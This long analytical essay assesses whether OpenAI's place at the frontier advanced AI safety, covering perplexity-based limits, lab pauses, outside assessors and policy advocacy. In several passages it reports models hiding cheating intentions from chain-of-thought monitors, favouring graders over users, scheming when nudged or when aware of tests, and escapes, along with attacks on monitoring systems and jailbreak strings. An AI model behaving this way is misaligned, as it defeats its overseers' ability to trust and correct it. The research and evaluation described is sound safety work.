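A lower log-perplexity means better prediction. Raising *e* to that power gives the perplexity, which is the number of equally likely options that would leave the model just as uncertain. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of about 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of Pachocki's figures. The last column of the table converts them, assuming that he used natural logarithms, as researchers usually do.

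| Log-perplexity | What Pachocki links to it | Equally likely options |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | 2.7 |
| 0.91 | GPT-4 | 2.5 |
| 0.76 | A model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 2.1 |
| 0.68–0.70 | Further "transformative capabilities", which he expects | 2.0 |

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), from the evaluator METR, fits two straight lines to the scores OpenAI published for 13 models. The score fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. At the newer rate, OpenAI would match the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 in about six months, and would get from 0.76 to the 0.68–0.70 range in roughly five or six months. Labs that want a limit near that range therefore have very little time to negotiate it.

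Perplexity has one clear advantage over compute as a basis for limits. Labs keep finding ways to train better models with the same number of chips, and a cap on compute would miss that progress. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who made this point but doubted that perplexity was exactly the right measure.

However, it works poorly for comparing companies. OpenAI tested its models on text from its own codebase, so rivals cannot test theirs on the same text unless OpenAI shares it. Mowshowitz adds that labs divide text into tokens differently and train on different data, which also changes the score. He suggests first tracking each lab's progress over time and leaving comparisons between labs for later.

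Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's scores in return, but described three drawbacks. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, sets out these drawbacks with figures.

His first objection is that perplexity measures only pretraining and misses what a model learns in RL. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same perplexity, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of general ability. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 137 on the index, while o3 scores 149. A limit set by perplexity would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

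The measure is also easy to cheat. A lab could stay under the limit by adjusting its training to make its perplexity look worse without making the model any weaker. Finally, a limit on pretraining alone would lead labs to do more RL, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to teach models unintended behavior. Anthropic uses thousands of RL training environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

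This last objection is awkward for OpenAI because RL was the stage it had paused in the summer, and a limit based only on perplexity would have been irrelevant to that decision. But Pachocki had suggested combining perplexity with other measurements, so his position and Kaplan's are similar. Kaplan would add measurements of a model's general ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

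### What the 30 November statement leaves open

Altman and Brockman published their proposal for shared limits on superintelligence a week after Pachocki's post. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. A lab would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do, and perplexity would help measure progress towards that threshold.

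Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that labs kept to it, or what would happen to a lab that didn't. Without a specific number, competing labs can each believe they are still below the limit, and they cannot know whether their rivals are below it unless someone checks. If breaking the agreement carries no penalty, the lab that breaks it gains the most.

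They also wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrendered people's control over the future. That would be a remarkable promise for a company whose finances depend on building ever better models, but so far it requires OpenAI to give up nothing, since no stated condition would make the company stop. Pachocki's scores are a more convincing sign of good faith because, as he acknowledged, publishing them would give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood.

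A shared limit would be easier for OpenAI to honor than the Charter's stop-and-assist clause, which requires it to give up its own attempt. If the other labs also committed to the limit, every lab would stop at the same point, and OpenAI could be cautious without losing its position.

Anthropic had announced its own measures hours earlier. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a "speed limit" on AI development. Anthropic was delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, mainly to improve its security and alignment. It would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build later ones. These commitments are modest, but outsiders can tell what Anthropic has promised and for how long.

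### The antitrust suit

Labs that slow down together may also be breaking the law. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, claiming that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*).

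American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit output, but a company may decide on its own to produce less. OpenAI paused in August while Anthropic said it had no need to, and in September Altman was still discussing with staff whether rivals could be persuaded to join him. These events count against the subscribers' claim. But leaders who repeatedly call for the same restraint in public can signal their intentions to each other without meeting.

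Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that labs could discuss safety. Altman thought safety work did not need to wait for one. Most of the experts who contributed to *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a collection from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

The legal risk probably grows as a joint limit becomes more effective. If each lab chooses to adopt a published standard, which is how Kaplan describes Pachocki's proposal, the companies haven't promised each other anything. But if they agree on one number, inspect each other and punish whoever exceeds it, they have most of the features of a cartel, however good their reasons. The parts missing from the 30 November statement are therefore the ones labs would find hardest to supply without a government. A law that set the limit would remove much of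 this difficulty, since companies could comply without making an agreement with each other.

### What the pauses cost

Supporters of the technical leadership clause can fairly say that only a frontier lab could have done most of this. If a lab with outdated models stops training, it removes little danger and puts no pressure on its rivals. An outsider also cannot publish the perplexity of an unreleased model. Kaplan wrote that he was "responding in kind" when he published Anthropic's scores, 12 days after Pachocki published OpenAI's. Evidence of influence among peers is rarely more direct, and the exchange took far less time than a disclosure law would have.

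The public had to rely on OpenAI's word for when each pause began and what it covered, and reporters gave different dates. OpenAI has since let in outside assessors, who may be able to confirm the next pause.

Critics can point to Altman and Brockman's complaint that OpenAI had paused "at a real competitive cost". If a pause of a few weeks did that much harm, a lab at the frontier has very little room for caution unless its rivals slow down too. Similarly, in Fudenberg and Koh's model of two competing firms, the leading firm gains from restraint only when the other responds. Anthropic did not follow OpenAI in August. It delayed its own model in November but gave its own reasons, so nothing connects that decision to OpenAI's example.

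How much slowing down set OpenAI back is uncertain. It lost little ground on public tests, where it stayed almost level with Anthropic through the autumn. The commercial damage may have been greater, because OpenAI's revenue stalled after it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, though the weak reception of the replacement model may explain that too. OpenAI also had to pay for its new monitoring, and The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that it would not bill customers for this.

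OpenAI also ruled out listing its shares in 2026, citing AI safety. Curry thought in *OpenAI’s 2026 IPO Delay* (2026) that this might give Anthropic more room for its own listing, which has since gone ahead. Given its losses, OpenAI could have had other reasons to wait.

Pausing training may have offset part of its own cost by freeing some chips to serve paying customers. Siddiqui reports that in September so many people were using Astra that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan.

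OpenAI was therefore most cautious in a year when it had almost no lead, so a lead cannot have made that caution possible. Alarming incidents and the company's own rules explain it better. But every known pause was short enough to keep OpenAI at the frontier, and Altman's remark in October suggests that he would not have accepted one that let the company fall behind. OpenAI has not yet had to choose between caution and its place at the frontier, as it would if a safety problem took six months to fix and Anthropic kept going.

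## What frontier status has changed in safety research and other labs' practice

Anthropic's decision to publish its perplexity scores 12 days after OpenAI did is the kind of influence the technical leadership clause promises. Most claims about OpenAI's influence are harder to check, because several labs and outside groups were often working on the same idea. OpenAI's place at the frontier deserves credit for a change in safety practice if:

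1. Other developers or researchers adopted the change.
2. It needed frontier models, or the standing that comes from building them.
3. It would probably not have come as soon without OpenAI.

The second condition excludes good work that OpenAI's researchers could have done anywhere. The third is needed because Google and Anthropic are also at the frontier and might have done the same thing.

| Change | Did others adopt it? | Did it need the frontier? | Sooner because of OpenAI? | Credit due |
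|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training from human feedback | Yes, all the leading labs | Only to apply it to large language models | Probably | Substantial, shared with DeepMind |
| Keeping models' reasoning readable | Partly | Yes, at first | Probably, by some months | Some, shared with other labs and outsiders |
| OpenAI and Anthropic testing each other's models | Only as a pilot | Standing more than models | Yes | Some, shared with Anthropic |
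| Preparedness Framework | Yes | Standing helped | Probably not | Little |
| Superalignment research | Some researchers | Yes | Probably | A little |
| Embedded outside assessors | Too early to tell | Yes | No | Little |

### Training from human feedback

In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train an AI system on people's judgements. A person sees two of the system's attempts at a task and picks the better one. From many such choices, a second model, called a reward model, learns to give every attempt a score. If attempts A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the predicted probability that the person prefers A is

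P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A)).

A two-point advantage therefore means an 88% chance. Reinforcement learning then trains the system to produce attempts with high scores. People can use this method to teach a goal they recognise but cannot write as a formula. The 2017 team used about 900 choices to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

OpenAI later applied the method to language models. In early 2022 it reported that people preferred answers from a small model trained this way to answers from GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. OpenAI used the same approach for ChatGPT, and every leading lab now trains its models on some form of human or AI feedback.

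OpenAI did not have to be at the frontier to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback. The team worked with video games and simulated robots when OpenAI had only about 600 graphics processors, and DeepMind deserves half the credit. Applying the method to large language models required a frontier model, which OpenAI had early. Anthropic and DeepMind published similar work in 2022, so OpenAI's position probably brought this step forward by a year or two at most. But Anthropic's team included people who had developed the method at OpenAI, so its work is weak evidence that the idea would have spread anyway.

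This is OpenAI's strongest case, although the method also made language models pleasant enough to sell and so helped to start the rush that followed ChatGPT. The method also has a safety problem, since a model can learn to please whoever scores it. Apollo Research tests AI models for scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers' intentions. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes joint work with OpenAI that found a version of this scoring problem. As reinforcement learning went on, models could increasingly favour satisfying a grader over doing what the user had asked.

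### Keeping reasoning readable

In March 2025, six months after OpenAI released the first widely available reasoning model, its researchers reported that a monitor caught far more cheating on programming tasks when it could read a model's chain of thought as well as its actions. They also found that a model penalised for thinking about cheating learned to hide its intentions and kept cheating.

Researchers outside OpenAI were working on the same problem. METR argued for readable and honest reasoning one day after OpenAI published its results. That July, more than 40 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations described this kind of monitoring as promising but fragile in a joint paper. They asked developers to measure how well monitors can read each model's reasoning, and to consider the effect on monitoring before changing how they train. The two lead authors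 worked at the UK government's AI Security Institute and at Apollo Research.

OpenAI contributed important evidence and several of the signatures. It could study the problem early because it had the models, but its head start was short. From January 2025, anyone could download DeepSeek's R1 and see its reasoning, so outside researchers could soon have run similar experiments.

Labs have adopted part of the recommendation. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each participating company let METR read the unedited reasoning of its most capable internal models. Keeping that reasoning readable has been harder. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 even though Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what its reasoning revealed.

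### Testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, and they published the results in August. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic argued that designing such tests involves so many choices that "no single research team can explore the full space" of good ideas. OpenAI's o3 came out as better aligned than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Anthropic published this result even though it favored a competitor, which is some evidence that the exercise was sincere.

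Customers could already use these models, so an outside group could have run many of the same tests. But the two labs relaxed some of their safeguards for each other, which made the tests more informative. They could also bargain as equals because each had a model the other wanted to examine, while an outsider has none to offer in exchange.

OpenAI called the exercise a pilot. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists cross-testing among several ways labs could work together, along with reporting incidents to each other and sharing compute for safety work. He argues that fear of antitrust action may deter them, even if it is unfounded. METR's 2026 report suggests that using a neutral evaluator could avoid part of this difficulty. METR examined several companies' unreleased models, which is more than OpenAI and Anthropic showed each other,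 and the companies did not have to share secrets with a competitor. However, each company decided which of its non-public information METR could publish.

### The origin of the Preparedness Framework

OpenAI claims that its Preparedness Framework helped inspire the commitments 16 labs made in 2024. That claim depends partly on who first proposed capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which a developer must have stronger safeguards in place.

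METR worked out this idea before OpenAI adopted it. At the time METR was a team called ARC Evals within the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit in Berkeley. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), published on 26 September 2023, asks five things of a developer:

- **Limits.** Which test results would mean that it is unsafe to continue?
- **Protections.** Which safeguards does the developer need at its present level?
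- **Evaluation.** How will it notice in time that a model is approaching a limit?
- **Response.** Is it prepared to pause if it cannot improve the safeguards quickly?
- **Accountability.** How can others check that it keeps its promises?

Anthropic (2023) had put the first such policy into effect a week earlier, and thanked ARC Evals for "substantial advice and collaboration". OpenAI published its own policy in December, which the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely* found "structurally similar" to METR's outline, with new terminology. In 2025 OpenAI added an exception that applies when rivals are careless, and METR's text already had a similar one.

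OpenAI did make improvements. SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, welcomed OpenAI's plan to repeat safety tests each time effective compute (compute adjusted for better training methods) doubled. Anthropic planned to repeat them after each fourfold increase, which would mean half as many rounds of tests for the same growth. The first version of OpenAI's framework also covered persuasion, which the current version leaves out.

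METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts 12 companies with published frontier safety policies by December 2025, nine of which use capability thresholds. OpenAI's adoption of such a policy probably helped the practice spread, because a policy shared by two leading labs looks more like an industry standard than one lab's experiment. But METR and Anthropic have a much better claim to have started the practice, and Anthropic would have set an example for other companies even without OpenAI.

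The best argument for OpenAI's position is that METR's founders learned many of their skills at a frontier lab. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center and co-developed the idea with ARC Evals, had worked on human feedback at OpenAI. Beth Barnes, who started ARC Evals, had also worked there. Their team had tested GPT-4 and Claude before release, so it knew something about the newest models. This shows that experience inside a frontier lab is useful, but both had left OpenAI before they had this influence.

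The policies are widespread, but most are weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded all 12 and found many commitments too vague to predict what a company would do or to establish whether it had kept its word. The median score was 18%, and a company that combined the best practices of all the others would score 54%.

### Superalignment and the people who left

If being at the frontier helps safety research mainly by providing compute, the superalignment team should have been the clearest example. OpenAI announced the team, led by Sutskever and Leike, in July 2023, gave it four years to finish its work, and promised it 20% of the compute the company had already secured.

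The team soon ran an experiment that few outsiders could have attempted. People training a superhuman system would be less capable than the system, so the researchers used a weak AI model to stand in for them. This model, about as capable as GPT-2, made many mistakes in labelling examples, and the researchers trained GPT-4 on those labels. With a modified training method, GPT-4 reached roughly the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks, well above the weak model. Other researchers have since repeated the approach with smaller, open models. The result is promising, but it depends on how closely a weak model's mistakes resemble a person's.

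OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after ten months. Kahn's sources said the company never delivered the promised compute. Even if it had, the team's share would have shrunk quickly, because the promise was for a fixed amount, a fifth of the compute OpenAI had in mid-2023. If OpenAI's total compute tripled every year, as its Nvidia capacity roughly did in 2024 and 2025, that amount would be about 7% of the total after one year and 2% after two. A company's growth at the frontier therefore does not automatically increase the compute its safety researchers can use.

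Leike moved to Anthropic that month to lead similar work. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had helped develop its human-feedback training, followed in August. Brundage left in October, when OpenAI also disbanded the AGI readiness team he advised. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that Brundage launched AVERI, an AI auditing institute, in January 2026. AVERI's founding framework, which had 47 co-authors, defines four levels of assurance an audit can offer.

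These departures spread OpenAI's expertise, sometimes to places where it may do more good. They also weaken the argument for staying at the frontier, since several people who gained experience because of OpenAI's position decided they could use that experience better elsewhere.

Outside assessments of OpenAI are middling. In its July 2025 safety index, the Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI a C and Anthropic a C+, the highest grade any company received. In December both received a C+. These grades cover many aspects of company policy and predate the incidents of 2026. Not For Private Gain reports more encouraging testimony from the Musk trial. Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, said the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and the company had not resisted. The public doesn't know which models these were or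 why the committee was concerned.

### Influence without a frontier model

METR has changed how people describe AI progress and how companies write safety policies. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists METR's time horizon among the independent evaluations that supplement the company's own tests.

In August 2026 METR said it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on computing that year, roughly 700 times as much. METR achieves its influence with far less money, but it needs other organizations' models to measure.

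University researchers have influenced frontier AI using models they could run themselves. In 2023 a team led by researchers at Carnegie Mellon found strings of seemingly meaningless text that made small open models ignore their safety training. Many of the same strings worked on ChatGPT and other commercial chatbots. The same year, a Stanford team used models far smaller than GPT-4 to show how to train on people's preferences without a separate reward model. Meta later used the method for its Llama 3 models. The UK's AI Security Institute, which also has no frontier model, built Inspect, free testing software that METR and others have adopted.

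Other outside work depends on what the labs allow. In December 2024, Apollo Research could use public models to test six frontier systems, and it found that several would scheme if strongly nudged towards a goal, a result listed on its *Scheming research* page. It needed OpenAI's help to then train models not to scheme. In their joint experiment, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%, though some of that fall may have come from the model detecting that it was in a test.

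Access also affects how much evaluators can learn before a launch. Future of Life Institute (2025) published survey answers in which OpenAI said that it had given METR, Apollo Research and others early versions of o3 as well as the final candidates. METR still complained that it had relatively little time.

When OpenAI prepared gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone could download, it wanted to know how dangerous they could become if an attacker retrained them. It thought outsiders generally lacked the equipment to run the large experiments this required, so it asked them to review its methods instead. OpenAI adopted some of the changes they suggested. METR (2025), one of the reviewers, disclosed that OpenAI had asked it to remove a reference to an earlier draft from its own published account, because the company considered the draft confidential. METR said its conclusions did not change.

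The incidents of 2026 strengthened the case for deeper access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. To catch it, outsiders would have needed to see how the company trained, used and monitored its models internally. METR's experience supports this. In October 2026 it reported that one of its staff and a researcher from the nonprofit Redwood Research had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring system during three weeks of attacking it.

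Outsiders depend on frontier labs most when the danger arises inside the companies, though a law could require the labs to give them access.

### The embedded assessors

On 12 September 2026 Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes this as a response to a similar pledge from Anthropic. Ten days later OpenAI published four areas and seven principles to guide outside assessors' work, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). One principle was that the company should have time to fix what assessors found before publication.

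OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, names four organisations:

| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | Six staff for four months, with two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
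| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run that existing tests may have missed | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December, without payment |

Apollo Research now says that OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can also explain how any removal affects its conclusions. These terms are better than the ones OpenAI described a year earlier, when its contracts required assessors to get written approval before publishing anything.

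They still fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce's staff will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they may not publish results about it. The complete report will go to the Safety and Security Committee, which has authority over the company, but not to the public.

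Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She said conversations with colleagues "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list.

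Goodfire's role differs from the others'. Mowshowitz thinks it resembles contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI. This arrangement may improve safety faster than a public report would, but it gives outsiders little reason to trust OpenAI more.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR allows more. Сизов (2026) says in a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, that six METR staff received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. It cannot veto METR's reports, but it can remove information in categories agreed in advance.

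Even those terms leave the public with limited evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and list what was missing. Competition between labs directly limits openness here, because the most useful evidence about a frontier lab's progress is often what its competitors most want.

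### Which lab moved the other

Anthropic has usually been first to accept outside scrutiny, but not always:

| Practice | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Policy with capability thresholds | September 2023 | December 2023 |
| METR's published review of non-public safety evidence | 28 October 2025 | 23 October 2025 |
| METR's report on attacking its internal monitoring | March 2026 | October 2026 |
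| Announcement of embedded assessors | 15 October 2026 | 16 November 2026 |
| Perplexity scores | 4 December 2026 | 22 November 2026 |

A lab that adopts a practice first has not necessarily influenced the labs that adopt it later. METR advised Anthropic on its 2023 policy and published the outline that OpenAI's policy resembles, so OpenAI may have been following METR. The October 2025 reviews were also of different kinds. OpenAI had asked for comments on one set of experiments before it released gpt-oss that August. Anthropic gave METR internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees for a broader review of its risk report, according to METR.

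The two clearest cases suggest influence in opposite directions. Altman made his pledge on assessors after Anthropic made its own, and Kaplan published Anthropic's perplexity scores in reply to OpenAI's. The pledge on assessors was the more demanding commitment, but OpenAI has so far delivered a weaker version of it. A White House accord also influenced both companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) mentions the accord, in which companies promised to work with outside auditors, and OpenAI presented its own programme as fulfilling it.

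Anthropic's example seems to have influenced OpenAI on outside scrutiny more than the reverse. This gives some support to defenders of the technical leadership clause, because Anthropic had that influence as a frontier competitor, and its founders learned to build frontier models at OpenAI. But in these cases OpenAI mostly changed under pressure from others, which it could have done without trying to lead.

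## What frontier status has changed in government policy

Labs can copy each other's safety practices, but only a government can require every developer to follow them. This makes policy the most important test of the Charter's claim that "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". Officials can give a company access by inviting it to speak, let it shape the agenda by discussing its proposals, or adopt those proposals. Adoption matters most when it legally binds developers.

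OpenAI has had plenty of access since 2023, but little of what it asked for or promised has become law:

| Occasion | What OpenAI proposed or promised | What became binding |
|---|---|---|
| Senate testimony, May 2023 | A federal agency to license powerful AI | Nothing |
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Outside testing, security and labelling of AI content | Reporting duties for the largest models, from October 2023 to January 2025 |
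| Agreements with US and UK institutes, from 2023 | Early access to its models | Nothing |
| Senate testimony, May 2025 | One light set of federal rules | Nothing |
| Policy proposals, June–September 2026 | Mandatory national safety rules | No federal law by mid-September |
| UN Security Council, September 2026 | Common international standards | Nothing |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Disclosure, shutdown mechanisms and incident alerts | Nothing |

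### Opposite requests to the Senate

On 16 May 2023 Altman proposed to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee an agency that would license AI work above a certain scale and could revoke licences. He also wanted independent audits and safety standards, including tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape. Gary Marcus, an AI critic and retired psychology professor who testified beside him, also called for an agency. That September the subcommittee's leaders, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, published an outline for a law that would create a licensing body. Altman had helped put licensing on the agenda, but Congress did not create the agency.

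Two months after the hearing, OpenAI and six other companies made voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to have outsiders test their models before release, protect model weights from theft and develop ways to mark AI-generated content. In October President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of very large models to report their safety test results to the government. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. OpenAI can claim some of the credit for these measures, along with the six other companies and an administration that was already looking for rules.

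The testing agreements have lasted longer. OpenAI promised Britain early access to its models in 2023 and signed an agreement with the US AI Safety Institute in August 2024. The testing continued after the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user, and built an attack that bypassed its protections about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, according to brainai-pro.pages.dev's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), which summarises the company's own account. The testing made ChatGPT Agent safer, but OpenAI took part voluntarily.

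Altman took the opposite position in his second major Senate appearance, on 8 May 2025. He told the Commerce Committee that requiring government approval to release powerful AI would be "disastrous" for America's lead, and asked for a single, light federal framework. Congress did not pass one. Later in May, the House voted to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but in July the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1.

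The absence of a federal law shows that Altman's 2023 request failed. It isn't evidence that he persuaded anyone in 2025, because a company that opposes heavy regulation gets much of what it wants when Congress does nothing.

### Asking for mandatory rules

OpenAI returned to the idea of binding rules in June 2026, when its *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposed a stronger CAISI, wider government preparation for the dangers of frontier AI, and a federal framework based on state safety laws. MLex's *OpenAI says democratic governments need to determine AI safeguards* (2026) quotes OpenAI's principle that "democratic governments — not private companies acting alone" must ultimately determine the rules.

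OpenAI proposes what it calls "reverse federalism", in which states pass similar laws and Congress then turns them into a national standard. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026), Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, credits California, New York and Illinois with moving the country towards a common baseline. So the company's main federal proposal builds on work that state legislators and campaigners had already done, and they influenced OpenAI's agenda on this subject at least as much as it influenced theirs.

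The timing also makes it hard to credit OpenAI with starting the discussion in Washington. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* notes that the blueprint appeared a day after a White House executive order on advanced AI. Altman met congressional leaders the same week, and two members of the House had their own draft bill.

By September OpenAI's requests had become more urgent. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for mandatory rules based on what a model can do, applying only to the few labs building the most capable systems. The rules would include common tests, independent assessments and incident reports. Euronews' *OpenAI makes U-turn and calls for binding national AI safety rules* (2026) described this as a reversal, which is fair compared with May 2025. Compared with 2023, it looks more like a partial return,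 since Altman had then asked for standards and audits, as well as a licensing requirement that Lehane did not revive.

Six days later OpenAI backed parts of a bill called the FRONTIER Act. OpenAI had never before supported a federal requirement for outside audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The bill's sponsors had introduced it on 23 July, nearly eight weeks earlier, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). OpenAI's endorsement could help the bill pass, but the sponsors had not needed it to introduce the bill.

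The same is true of four California bills that Lehane endorsed, which covered independent assessors, AI auditors, children's chatbots and gene synthesis. The legislature had already passed all four, so OpenAI could influence only the governor's decision to sign. Lehane acknowledged that the company had previously declined to endorse some of them and reconsidered because of the recent jump in capabilities. OpenAI's support for independent audits in Massachusetts could matter more, because legislators there were still considering the bill.

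Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Senators were no closer to agreement. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) described OpenAI as the most supportive of the bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee.

### Trump refuses

In September 2026, Altman, Amodei and Musk all called on the industry to slow down. Their agreement made this an unusually good test of how much influence frontier status gives AI leaders over government policy. Two days later, Trump told reporters in Ireland that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*).

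NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) describes the executives as wanting to put "the brakes" on AI. Trump called the warnings exaggerated and blamed "negative forces". By 14 September he was saying the country needed only a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*.

*Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) attributes Trump's position to rivalry with China and a preference for minimal regulation. At the UN the following week, he said that America was "leading now over China by a lot" and would stay ahead. The success of American frontier labs had thus become a reason to refuse their leaders' requests. OpenAI had itself invoked American leadership in AI when it wanted support for Stargate. Trump would probably have taken the same view anyway, but the company was now arguing against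 a position it had encouraged.

Trump dismissed a warning from three of the leading AI builders together, which should have been hard to do if building the models makes a warning more believable. Altman still had access to the president, since AI executives were due to meet with him at the end of the month. *Sam Altman* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman planned to pace OpenAI's work without waiting for Congress. The labs' White House accord on outside auditors is not a law.

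### The Security Council and the Paris Call

In July, Altman wrote in the Financial Times that the United States should lead an international forum to set AI standards and assess risks. Countries and companies that followed the forum's rules would get access to the technology, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI Calls For US To Take Lead in Global Efforts* (2026) reports that on 22 September OpenAI again asked the United States to lead on technical standards.

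The next day Altman briefed the UN Security Council at a meeting that France convened. It was the Council's first on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026). Altman argued that no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable. He wanted countries to agree on how to test capabilities, assess risks and keep human oversight, so that they could compare evidence and verify compliance.

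He also denied that OpenAI was "locked in a race" that prevented it from slowing down. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had both released new models in the week since their leaders' calls to "pace the frontier". The phrase echoes the title of the petition that lab employees signed in July.

A Security Council briefing is not binding. The day before this one, Trump told the UN that the United States "rejects" global attempts to regulate AI, and the country can veto any Council resolution as a permanent member.

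On 9 November OpenAI signed the Paris Call, which President Emmanuel Macron had organised. The signatories include:

- **Developers**, who promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to build mechanisms for shutting models down, even during training and internal use.
- **Governments**, which promise secure channels for whistleblowers and recognise a need for laws that make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage.

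Both groups also promise to share warnings about serious incidents. The shutdown commitment is the most concrete, and it was clearly relevant after the summer's escapes.

Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) leaves developers a great deal of room. They promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in a way consistent with their existing arrangements. They also promise to comply with standards that national authorities establish or recognise, which adds little for an American company until America has such standards.

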